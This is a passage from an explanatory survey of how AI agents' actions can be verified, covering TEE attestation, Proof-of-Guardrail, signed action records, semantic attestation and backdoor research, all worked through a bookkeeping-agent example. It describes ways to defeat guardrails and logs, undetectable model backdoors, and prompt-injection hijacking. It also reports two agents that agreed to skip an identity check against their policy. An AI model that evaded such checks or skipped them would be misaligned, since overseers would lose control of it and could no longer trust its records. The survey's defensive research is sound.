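4. The wrapper computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*) and requests a report containing *m* and *d*.
5. The user checks the report's signature, compares *m* with the measurement of the published wrapper, and recomputes *d* from the message and the response.

In the bookkeeping example, *x* could be a request to pay the supplier's invoice, *r* a payment order for 900 euros, and the guardrail the spending check. If the service later changes the order to 9,000 euros, the order no longer matches *d*. If it removes the spending check from the wrapper, *m* changes. Altering the report invalidates the signature.

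The spending check also depends on how much the agent has already spent, but a Nitro Enclave has no permanent storage of its own. Suppose the wrapper saves the running total in an encrypted file on the service's disk. After the agent has spent 1,300 euros, the service could restart the enclave and give it an older copy of the file, from when the total was 600. The old file is genuine, so the check would approve another 900 euros and the real total would reach 2,200. This is called a rollback attack. To prevent it, the wrapper needs a way to identify the latest version of the file, such as a counter that the operator can't turn back.

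### Keys that only the program holds

A bank may not want to check a hardware report for every payment, so the program in the TEE can generate a key pair and put the public key in the data field of a single report. After checking that report, the bank only has to check an ordinary signature on each payment order. An employee of the bookkeeping service cannot forge the signature, because the private key never leaves the TEE. The program generates the keys itself because an operator who supplied them could have kept a copy.

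The same technique can secure a connection. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes putting the key for an encrypted connection in the report, which shows the user that the attested program is at the other end.

Giving a program sole control of a password-protected account is harder than giving it sole control of a cryptographic key. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an experiment in which the developers wanted to show that no person could post from an AI agent's Twitter account. A program inside an Intel TDX machine first took over an email account that had no recovery options and replaced the password with one the program had generated. It then changed the Twitter password, linked the Twitter account to that email address, and removed any phone number, connected app or open session through which the developers could have got back in. It requested a report containing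 the account's name only after it had finished these steps.

The developers limited this arrangement to seven days, after which the program revealed the passwords so they could recover the account. They could also switch the machine off at any time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* similarly notes that an operator can still shut down the servers running agents that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets. The Twitter agent's language model ran outside the TEE, and the program reached it through a service called OpenRouter, so followers had to trust OpenRouter to return what the model had written.

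A signature from such a key shows which program sent an order, but not who prompted it. If the program accepts instructions from the bookkeeping service's staff, an employee can ask the agent to pay a friend and the order will carry a valid signature. One remedy is to check the policy where the key is kept. According to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), the company Turnkey keeps signing keys in TEEs, so the agent never holds a key and can only request a signature, and Turnkey can check limits on payees and amounts when signing.

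*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for agents that log in to online services. A separate program holds the keys and signs only within a mandate that a person has approved. It also sends each service a rating of how well the keys are protected: 0 for ordinary software, 2 for a TPM, and 3 for a TEE that also isolates the agent's code. A bank could then require level 3 for payments without understanding each manufacturer's reports. Ganesan has not yet fully implemented the design.

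### Testing Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues tested their system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat on messaging platforms, with GPT-5.1 as its model. They ran it in an AWS Nitro Enclave. The wrapper was the enclave's entire software image, including a Linux kernel, libraries and a start-up script. The script isolated the enclave from the network and started a local server that was the agent's only route to a language model. This server applied the guardrail to the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs.

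The two guardrails were Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a tool that checks factual claims by searching the web.

The researchers then tampered with the system, changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100, and the response in another 100. The checks detected every change. Hashes and signatures should detect such changes, so the result mainly shows that the researchers put the parts together correctly.

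| Step | Without TEE | With TEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing a response (ToxicChat messages) | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing a response (factual questions) | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Jin and colleagues attribute the delay to encryption and to the proxies that carry the enclave's network traffic. Producing a report added about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. These delays would hardly matter to an agent that pays invoices overnight.

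The machine cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a very small one that could run OpenClaw without a TEE for about one cent an hour. The difference is about $4.40 a day. The enclave needs the larger machine because it has to keep its whole software image in memory.

In a demonstration on Telegram, a user asked the agent whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token. The agent advised against it and supplied a report on its answer. In this version, the agent requests the report by calling a tool, and the hash covers the response but not the question. The developer may control the channel through which users talk to the agent, and could then take the answer "Yes, that is safe" from a harmless question and show it, with its report, to someone who had asked a dangerous one. The full design prevents this by including the user's message in the hash, and a payment agent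 should do the same.

### What the proof leaves open

In Jin and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 59% of the content it flagged was actually unsafe. This gives an F1 score of 0.56, where 1 is perfect. A valid proof would therefore show that the guardrail ran, even though it missed nearly half of the unsafe content. Loki scored higher, at 0.76, for detecting false claims.

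Users need the guardrail's code to compute the expected measurement, so a dishonest developer has the code too and can privately test responses until a harmful one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gets false advice past its guardrail and still presents a valid proof.

The wrapper can also have weaknesses. The developer's agent enters the enclave after the TEE has measured the wrapper, and an agent that can run commands there might bypass the guardrail. For example, it could send a response of its own choosing to the part of the wrapper that requests reports. The TEE would still sign the report with the correct measurement, because the developer did load the published wrapper. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers supply only prompt text, not executable code. That would rule out agents that come with their own programs, unless those programs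 run outside the enclave.

In the experiments, Llama Guard itself ran outside the enclave, on a service the wrapper reached through OpenRouter. The report therefore shows that the wrapper requested a verdict, but not that the service ran Llama Guard to produce it. A secure connection can confirm that the wrapper reached the genuine service, but Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust that service.

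These problems are smaller for the bookkeeping company. Its spending check is a short program that fits inside the enclave, and a correct version makes no errors because it only has to compare each payment with the remaining budget. Testing payments in advance would not help the service find one that breaks the budget and still passes. Proof-of-Guardrail is much stronger evidence for a simple rule like this than for a model that judges content, provided that the running total is right and the agent can't run code inside the enclave.

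### Linking a model to its test results

A TEE can also provide evidence about the model. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe a way to show users that the model answering them is the one an auditor tested. The method also keeps the model secret from the auditor and the test questions secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to pass.

1. A TEE starts from a public software image, generates a pair of keys and puts the public key in a report.
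2. The developer and the auditor check the report. The developer uses the key to send the model in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
3. The TEE runs the tests and signs a report that links the hashes of the model, test code and questions to the overall score. This report goes into a public log.
4. When users later interact with the model, another TEE checks that its hash matches the one in the log. Each response comes with a report that links the model, its score, the user's prompt and the response.

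Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which could not use a GPU (the kind of chip that normally runs large models). They ran three benchmarks of 500 prompts each on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In the enclave, the model produced 1.8 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on the GPU, $2.61 on an unprotected ordinary processor and $5.80 in the enclave. Moving from the GPU to the ordinary processor therefore multiplied the cost by about 22, and moving from there into the enclave multiplied it by another 2.2.

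An audit score describes a model's results over a set of tests, while Proof-of-Guardrail concerns a single response. Suppose a model rejects 99% of forged invoices in an attested audit. The company can confirm that this model handled last night's invoice, but not whether the invoice was a forgery that the model missed.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a design that also covers what the model reads. Intended for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications, it records a hash of the original application and another of the cleaned-up text that the model receives. This helps an auditor detect whether the agency left out part of an application. A supplier could use a similar record to check that the bookkeeping agent received the invoice the supplier sent.

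### Several agents in one protected machine

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system for agents that depend on models, prompts, tools and other agents from different suppliers. Its Trusted Agent Platform runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine that also has a protected GPU. Giving each agent its own protected virtual machine would be slow and wasteful, since each takes about 18 seconds to start and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 on a server.

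The design has three levels of privilege. A small monitor at the top measures the software as it loads. The platform and a program called the orchestrator run in the middle, and the agents and models run at the bottom with no direct access to the network. When an agent wants to call a tool or contact another agent, the orchestrator checks the request against a policy, which makes it the reference monitor. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment that supports not leaving such checks to the agents. Two agents were supposed to verify each other's identity, but in one run they agreed to skip the check in one direction, against their stated policy.

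Omega's policies can restrict which tools an agent uses, what values it sends them and how often it calls them. One sample policy asks the user to approve every transfer, to guard against an attacker who tells the agent to add 1,000 to each one. The bookkeeping company would need a different rule, because its owner is asleep and can't approve transfers. The policy language can limit the size and number of payments, but it has no function for adding up past payments. The closest approximation to the 2,000-euro budget is a rule such as "at most four payments of up to 500 euros", which would block the legitimate payment of 900.

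To save time, Omega measures each component once and reuses the measurement. The first task requires about 8 seconds to attest the platform, 16 for the model and 2 for the agent. Each later task adds about 0.2 seconds to hash its input and output. The final report links the result to the model, the agent and the policy. Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to verify that a user who accepts this report has a result from a genuine copy of Omega, assuming that the hardware's own attestation works.

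Omega also protects stored data against rollback. The Trusted Agent Platform gives each saved entry a number from a trusted counter and checks that number when it reads the entry back. It would therefore detect an old running total supplied by the bookkeeping service.

Bodea and colleagues tested a prototype that did not yet have the three privilege levels or the measured start-up. Its agents took 7% longer per step than agents in ordinary virtual machines, and the researchers estimate that switching between the levels would add at most 0.03%. But the experiments did not test the barrier meant to keep a hijacked agent away from the policy checks.

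External tools also remain outside the protected machine, so a report can cover the payment order an agent sent but not what the bank did with it. Forough and colleagues conclude that the hardware is ready for some specific uses, but no widely established system yet protects an agent from end to end.

### Protected GPUs in use

Schnabl and colleagues' cost figures are now out of date, because current TEEs can include GPUs. In April 2025 NVIDIA released a mode that protects eight H100 or H200 GPUs, and the switches that connect them, as part of one confidential virtual machine. The attestation report covers both. This mode leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted to save time, but the newer Blackwell servers encrypt them.

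Each Blackwell GPU has its own signing key, which the manufacturer builds into the chip. NVIDIA reports that these GPUs run models at up to 98% of their unprotected speed. That is the vendor's best case, but Bodea and colleagues also measured a loss of less than 3% on an H100.

Customers can already rent this hardware from Google Cloud, which offers confidential virtual machines with Blackwell GPUs. Google Cloud quotes the head of Vertebrae, a company that processes workplace discussions, as saying that the company needs signed evidence that both the processor and the GPU are running in a TEE. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% said their organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% said theirs were piloting or testing it.

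According to VentureBeat, 84% of respondents to the same survey had trouble validating attestation reports. A small company that uses a bookkeeping agent would probably have to pay an audit firm or rely on its bank to check them.

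## Signed records of each action

Proofs and attestation reports both take specialised tools to produce and check. Some researchers argue that accountability needs only a signed record of each action, which the company can keep, hand to an auditor and check months later. Anyone with the right public key can check it without access to the agent or the operator's machines. Signed records also work for rules that nobody can write as a formula, because a person can read the record and judge whether the agent complied.

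Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, defends limiting what a record is meant to prove. A record shows that the holder of a certain key issued it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the agent was right or that its inputs were true. Toraman considers a record presented as proving more than it does worse than no record, because the reader cannot tell which claims it supports.

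### What a record contains

Suppose the bookkeeping service's payment gateway writes a record of the 900-euro payment. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that control agents' actions, requires such a record to include most of the fields below. It also requires records of actions the system refuses or postpones.

| Field | Entry for the payment |
|---|---|
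| Action | Pay 900 euros to the supplier at 03:00 |
| Authority | The service's agent, acting for the company |
| Policy version | Hash of the file with the budget and payee list |
| Decision | Allowed |
| Approval | None needed for listed payees within the budget |
| Outcome | The bank accepted the order |
| Previous hash | Hash of the record before this one |
| Signature | Made with the gateway's private key |

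*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) specifies how to calculate the policy hash, because the hash is useful only if an auditor can recompute it. The gateway hashes each policy file separately, lists the file names with their hashes, and hashes the list. If it instead joined the files and hashed the result, a file containing "ab" followed by one containing "c" would give the same hash as "a" followed by "bc".

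The decision and the outcome need separate evidence. An "allow" record shows that the gateway permitted the payment, and it stays valid even if the bank then refuses the order. Farley wants a second record, written after the tool has responded, and warns that readers often take permission as proof that the action was carried out.

Approval is the easiest field to fill with weak evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window. But the firm's policy requires a permission from a separate authorisation server, naming the recipient and the attachment, and the server never issued one, so the email broke the policy. For a payment, the equivalent would be an approval that names the payee and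 the amount, recorded by a system that the agent does not control, though even that would not show what the approver understood.

### A chain of three records

Suppose a fault in the spending check lets the agent make a third payment, of 700 euros, at four in the morning. The total is now 2,200 euros, which exceeds the budget, and whoever runs the service would like to hide this.

Each record contains the hash of the previous one. The toy hash from the TPM example can illustrate this if we apply it to the previous hash and the amount, although a real hash covers every field. For the 900-euro record, joining the previous hash, 18, to the amount, 900, gives 18900. Dividing that by 97 leaves a remainder of 82, which is the new record's hash.

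| Payment | Previous hash | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|
| 600 euros | 00 | 18 |
| 900 euros | 18 | 82 |
| 700 euros | 82 | 56 |

If someone changes the 900 to 400, the total falls to an acceptable 1,700 euros. But the altered record has the hash 67, which doesn't match the 82 stored in the next record. The signature on the altered record also fails.

The service can repair both if it holds the signing key. It puts 67 into the last record, which changes that record's hash from 56 to 91, and signs everything again. The new chain is consistent, so someone outside the service can detect the change only if they already have the old hash, 56.

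### Proof-Carrying Agent Actions

Wang's *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* builds a management system around records of this kind. It is meant for organisations that run agents on several platforms, where the same act, such as publishing a file, may appear as a typed command on one platform and a tool call on another. The system translates each into a common certificate, in five steps:

1. Before the action, it decides whether to allow it, block it, simulate it first or send it to a person.
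2. It opens a record of the action.
3. It records what the agent assumed, for example that an invoice was still unpaid.
4. It waits for approval if the policy requires it.
5. It adds the outcome and the evidence for it.

The "proof" is the resulting bundle of structured evidence, not a formal derivation that a checker could verify. An auditor can replay the decision by having the system recompute it from the stored data and report any missing evidence, changed policy or different result. A successful replay shows that the same rules give the same answer for the same recorded facts, but it doesn't show that those facts were true.

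It is useful for each record to include whether the approval step could have blocked the action. On some platforms the system can hold a payment until a person responds, while on others it is notified only after the payment is made. A record marked only "reviewed" would not distinguish these cases.

Wang tested the system on 24 scenarios, each replayed on four kinds of platform. The system chose the expected response in all 96 cases, compared with 58.3% for fixed rules and 37.5% for a single risk score. The perfect score is weak evidence and mainly shows that the software follows its own categories. The scenarios come from an in-house benchmark, and Wang has not published the benchmark or the exact thresholds.

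Accuracy fell to 87.5% when the system had no information about where data was going or whose account the agent was using. Removing the part that protects the records' integrity didn't change any decisions, but the fingerprints that should expose later changes to the records were no longer stable. The system also collected only 51.6% of the records it expected from the platforms, because some of them provide little information or provide it only after the event. A company using such a platform would have a certificate that lacks much of the supporting evidence.

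### The 2026 drafts

Several people have proposed common formats for these records as Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Anyone can submit an individual draft, which is not a standard and expires after six months unless its author replaces it.

*Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents* (Dembowski, 2026) focuses on checking the policy before each action and recording refusals. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) proposes records that an auditor can check offline. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) gives the log to an independent custodian. Emirdag and Toraman both build on SCITT (RFC 9943, June 2026), an IETF framework for registering signed statements in a public log.

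| Draft | Who signs | What protects the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Dembowski, April | The agent's own key | Hash of the previous record without its signature |
| Farley, August | Usually a proxy between agent and tools | Optional hash of the whole previous record |
| Sahu, August | A control point beside the agent | Hash of the previous record exactly as sent |
| Toraman, August | Whoever records actions at the control point | Hashes and sequence numbers, with optional signed checkpoints |
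| Emirdag, April | The operator | Complete sequence, held by an independent custodian |

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for recording whole sessions, including the messages exchanged, rather than single actions.

Who signs the records matters more than the differences in hashing. Dembowski promises in the introduction that neither the agent nor its operator can alter a record without detection. But in the draft's security section, Dembowski concedes that anyone who holds the signing key and can write to the file can rebuild the entire chain, as the bookkeeping service did above. The draft suggests a second signer or copies of the hashes in an outside log, but requires neither.

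Protecting privacy also makes the records in these drafts less useful. Farley forbids raw tool arguments in records, so an ordinary decision record would show that the agent had permission to use the payment tool, but not whom it paid or how much. A special spending record gives the amount and an approximate range for how much of the budget has been used. It has no field for the payee, so an auditor would need other data to check the payee against the company's list. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the details and erases them after a set period. The chain can still be verified after the erasure because its hashes do not depend on the encrypted copies.

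An IETF working group has adopted one related draft, AIMS, which covers agent identity and authorisation. According to Zhao, AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records, but the minimum fields for those records don't include details such as an email's recipient.

### When the operator writes the record

The main objection to signed records is that the software being judged usually writes them. A hash chain protects false entries just as well as true ones. Zhao cites *Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

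Sokolov's answer is to bind each record to a TPM quote. The verifier sends a nonce, and the server hashes the recorded outcome together with it. The TPM then signs this hash along with the measurements of the loaded software, so one signature covers both what the record claims and what the machine was running. The emulated-TPM experiment described earlier also covered this binding:

| Test | Result |
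|---|---|
| Expected measurements and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different measurement in place of the model's | Contested |
| An old quote sent in response to a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome presented with a genuine quote | Rejected |

Only the last test concerns action records. If the service obtained a quote for a 900-euro payment and later changed the amount in the record to 400 euros, the hash in the quote would no longer match the record.

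Sokolov pairs the verdict on the machine with a verdict on the record, which can be Authorised, Unauthorised or Indeterminate. In one pair, "Authorised, Contested", the record is in order but the machine was not running what the operator claimed. The experiment produced this pair, but it always used an authorised record, so it covered three of the nine possible pairs.

Sokolov calls the experiment a feasibility demonstration and acknowledges its limits. The TPM was emulated in ordinary software, so it offered no hardware protection. The verifier was a small substitute that did not check manufacturers' endorsements, the record was artificial, and Sokolov tested each verdict in only one way. The match between these verdicts and a full verifier's result format is also provisional.

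A real TPM would fix the first of these problems, but it would still sign whatever hash the software gave it. The quote can show that approved software was loaded and that nobody changed the recorded outcome later. If that software wrongly records a refused payment as accepted, the TPM will still sign the hash of the false record.

### Missing records

The bookkeeping service can hide the overspend more easily by deleting the last record than by altering the 900-euro one. The two records that remain add up to 1,500 euros, their signatures are valid and their hashes match. Deleting the 900-euro record would leave a broken link, but deleting the last one leaves nothing in the chain to show that it was once longer. Farley points out that the latest record is usually the one an operator would most like to hide.

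Missing records are even harder to detect. Zhao proves that no analysis of the operator's own records can solve this problem. For example, an agent might pay 600 and 900 euros one night and record both payments. On another night, it might make and record the same two payments but also pay 700 euros without recording it. The records are identical, so any method that reads only these records must give the same verdict for both nights. "Complied" would be wrong for the second night and "violated" would be wrong for the first, so a sound method can only answer "undecidable". Stronger signatures don't help, because the omitted payment doesn't change anything the operator signed.

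Showing a violation takes less evidence than showing compliance. One reliable bank entry for a payment to an unlisted payee proves that the agent broke the policy. To support the claim that the agent complied all night, the owner needs evidence that would have revealed any other payment. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

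Sequence numbers can reveal some missing records. In *HANSARD* (2026), separate recorders number every event on each channel they watch, such as tool calls or messages between agents. If event 2 later disappears, the jump from 1 to 3 exposes the gap. This works only if the operator cannot renumber the events, so the design keeps the recorders' signing keys in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The numbering covers only the channels that a recorder watches.

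An auditor can detect a deletion at the end of the chain only with a checkpoint, a signed statement such as "this chain has three records and the last hash is 56". The checkpoint must date from after the deleted record and be stored where the operator cannot reach it. A checkpoint taken after the 900-euro payment would match the shortened chain. If the auditor has no checkpoint, Toraman requires the verifier to report the question as unanswered rather than report that nothing is missing.

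The service could also keep two chains that each pass every check, and show one to the owner and the other to the auditor. The owner and auditor would find out only by comparing what they received, or by relying on a public log whose independent witnesses confirm that everyone sees the same version.

An outside witness can also write the record. *Notarized Agents* proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a record of it. In the example, the bank would sign what it received, encrypt the record so that only the company can read it, and add it to a public log. The bookkeeping service could neither forge the record nor remove it from the log. Creating a record takes about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time, and each record is under half a kilobyte.

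The operator of a Sello log could return only ten of twenty matching records, and all ten would pass verification. The company could guard against this by downloading the whole log or by having the bank publish to several logs. A bigger problem is that banks and other services have little reason to take part, and none had adopted the protocol when the paper appeared in mid-2026.

For payments, the bank statement already provides much of the same evidence. The owner can check the agent's records against it to find payments the agent apparently left out and records that may be false because they match no payment.

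### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as Zhao quotes it, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. This duty is not yet in force. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The new deadline is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Zhao. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, and one that pays supplier invoices probably does not.

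The Act does not require the stronger kinds of evidence. Sahu notes that neither the Act nor ISO/IEC 24970, a planned international standard for AI logging, prescribes a common record format with protection against tampering, but argues that a format only its author can check could not satisfy either. Article 12's basic requirement offers little support for this, since it covers recording and does not mention who must be able to verify the result. European standards may add detail, but in September 2026 the one on logging, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval, and ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft.

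Zhao adds that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. Zhao proposes that future guidance require a second, independent writer of records for every type of consequential action, and regular comparison of the two sets of records.

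## Attesting behaviour instead of identity

A second, independent record of each payment would help the bookkeeping company check what its agent did last night, but the company also wants some assurance about what the agent will do tonight. With attestation, a matching measurement identifies the software that will handle the money. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) argues that this is the wrong assurance, because a relying party wants to know how a program behaves and attestation certifies only which executable is running. The relying party still has to take the vendor's word that the program behaves well. Cryptography is good at certifying entities, according to the paper, but "it is not suitable for certifying behavior".

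They had four further objections:

- Attestation happens once, at the start of a session, and conveys nothing about the program's later state or the input it is working on.
- Patches multiply the hashes that a verifier must know. If users can apply any combination of ten patches, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the program.
- The same program has a different executable, and so a different hash, on each kind of machine.
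- Certificates are hard to withdraw, so a verifier may go on accepting one for some time after its issuer has revoked it.

The objections about patches and machines are weaker for a bookkeeping service than for the home computers of 2004, because the service can run one published software image on all its servers. The objections about behaviour and input apply at least as strongly to an AI agent.

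### A virtual machine that does the checking

Haldar and colleagues proposed using a trusted virtual machine to attest properties of a program. This is the kind of virtual machine that runs Java programs, sitting between the program and the computer. It can analyse Java code because the code keeps much of the structure its programmer gave it. It also controls the program and can watch what it does as it runs. A relying party sends a check to the virtual machine, which carries it out and signs the result.

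They built two prototypes. One was for a file-sharing network whose members accepted each other's messages without checking them, which attackers had exploited to flood chosen computers with traffic. The prototype verified that a computer announcing itself gave its own address and that any file it offered existed. Sending 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without this check. The other prototype was for a project that searches for very large prime numbers on volunteers' computers. The project's server sent each computer a test of its speed and arithmetic precision, and could use the signed results to decide what work to assign.

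With such a system, the bookkeeping company could send the rule "at most 2,000 euros in total" and have the virtual machine apply it to every payment order. The service could then update its agent without anyone having to publish a new hash. Rice's theorem implies that no analysis can settle every question about every program, but checking this rule only requires adding up the payments in a single run, which is easy.

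The approach still depends on attesting identity, because the relying party has to know that the virtual machine and its standard libraries are genuine. Haldar and colleagues used ordinary signed hashes for this. Their prototypes had no trusted hardware, so the chain of certificates began with the operating system. The legal scholar Bechtold, in a commentary also called *Semantic Remote Attestation*, thought it an open question whether the virtual machine could supply everything a relying party needs to know. Bechtold's more important objection was that the method works only for languages like Java, whose code keeps the necessary high-level information.

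### Certified properties and flows of information

In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble worried that ordinary attestation would let large companies shut out competitors. A film distributor could approve only a few common configurations and refuse computers that run Linux. A full list of a machine's software would also help anyone planning to attack it.

In their design, a third party trusted by both sides evaluates a configuration and signs a certificate stating that it has a certain property. For example, an audit firm might certify that three versions of the payment gateway enforce the budget. The server would then show the company that its measured configuration matches one of these certificates, and a zero-knowledge proof could keep it from revealing which one. Bechtold (2005) described the idea in *Property-based Remote Attestation* as translating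 properties into configurations and back.

The hard part is evaluating which properties a configuration has. Sadeghi and Stüble concede that doing this automatically is difficult, if not impossible, and suggest that proof-carrying code might help in the long term. Until then, the company trusts the audit firm's judgement instead of the vendor's. If someone finds a bug in a certified version, the firm also has to withdraw the certificate, which brings back the problem of revocation.

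Sailer's earlier Linux system measured programs as they loaded, so it missed what happens when a good program reads data from an untrusted source. *PRIMA* (Jaeger, Sailer and Shankar, 2006) therefore also measures the machine's access policy, the fixed rules about which programs may read and write what. The verifier uses these rules to draw a graph, with an arrow from one program to another if the second can read something the first can change. Every arrow into a trusted program must come from another trusted program or pass through a filter that rejects or cleans up bad input.

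In the bookkeeping example, the agent reads emails from strangers, so the verifier would treat it as untrusted. The gateway is trusted but has to accept orders from the agent, so it needs a filter, which could be the spending check. The verifier can then confirm from the access policy that the agent has no other way to influence the gateway. PRIMA doesn't need to measure the agent, because it already assumes that untrusted programs could be malicious.

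The verifier still has to judge from the gateway's code whether the filter is adequate. A filter that checks only an order's format would let through a correctly formatted payment to a thief.

### Why language models widen the gap

An expert can read the code behind an ordinary program's hash and often work out what the program will do with a given input. This is much harder with a language model, because its weights have none of the structure that Haldar and colleagues wanted to analyse, and because it processes its operator's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of text.

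Otsuka and colleagues point out that an attacker can inject instructions, steal credentials or misuse an agent's tools without changing the model. The hijacked agent still presents a valid certificate, signs with the right key and matches every reference value.

A relying party can still learn something from a model's identity. In Nguyen and Husain's simulated attacks, some models refused instructions that others carried out, so a company would have reason to prefer a model that has done well in such tests. Their system also checks each tool call against a policy. With all its checks on, it contained 84% of attacks, compared with 43% without them.

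### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

An auditor who examines a model's weights, and not just their hash, can still miss a backdoor, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company returns an accurate model with a backdoor that lets anyone who knows a secret key get an application approved by altering it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount. A payment agent could have the same kind of backdoor, which would let a supplier with the key get a false invoice approved.

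They gave two kinds of construction, with different guarantees.

The first technique can add a backdoor to any model. It runs a signature check alongside the model and overrides the model's answer when the input contains a valid digital signature. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, so testing won't expose the backdoor. This assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An auditor who can read the whole model might still notice the signature check.

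The second kind withstands inspection too, but the proofs cover only two simple types of neural network, each with a single hidden layer. Such a network computes many features of its input, adds them up with different weights, and approves if the total is positive or refuses if it is negative. Suppose three features contribute 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4. The total is 0.7, so the network approves. In one of the two constructions, the key is a small change to the input that reverses the sign of every contribution, so the total becomes −0.7 and the network refuses.

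The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm starts from. Even an auditor who has all the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell the result from an honest network. For one type of network, this holds if certain problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, are hard to solve. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. For the other type, it holds if a faint pattern hidden in random data is hard to find.

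This limits what a certificate of training could achieve. A cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data would be valid for the backdoored network as well. The proof would also have to show that the trainer generated the random numbers honestly, or the client would have to supply them.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept. Developers normally train a network much further after its random start. The signature-based backdoors can survive that training, but the 2022 paper leaves open whether those in the second result would. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the question to more complex networks. An auditor who finds no backdoor in a model from a developer with something to hide can't conclude that there is none, though these results don't suggest that a typical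 model has one.

Two of the original researchers later showed that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. They start from an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random, and the user needs 17 + 25. The user picks a random number, say 6, and has the program compute 17 + 6 = 23, then 25 − 6 = 19, and finally 23 + 19 = 42. All three answers are right together more than half the time, so the user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result. This works even if someone has sabotaged the answer to 17 + 25, because the user almost never asks the program for that sum.

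The method works because sums have a regular structure, which lets the user replace one question with several random ones. The paper proves similar results for models when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other regular functions. Whether an invoice is genuine probably doesn't depend on its text in any such regular way, so the method offers little help with a payment agent yet.

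A different reply concerns attackers who can only contaminate a model's training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model solely through the labels on poisoned examples. The argument is short:

1. If training on these examples installs the backdoor, then training is a way to learn the secret rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs.
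2. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule too.
3. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn efficiently, the attacker's training can't install it either.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples when the secret was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when it was hard.

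The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be difficult to get. Kaneko also explains that this result doesn't contradict the 2022 result, where the attacker controls the random numbers or the weights. This result should reassure a developer who worries about poisoned data more than a company that doesn't trust the developer.

### AEGIS

If neither a model's hash nor its weights reveal how it will behave, the remaining option is to watch what it does. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes "behavioral attestation" for agents on the computing clusters that research groups share. The threat is a hijacked authorised agent, which has a legitimate user's permissions but follows an attacker's instructions. It can send data out through its encrypted connection to the company that hosts its language model, which the cluster has to allow.

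Their system, AEGIS, watches system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel when it wants to open a file or connect to a network, for example. It works as follows:

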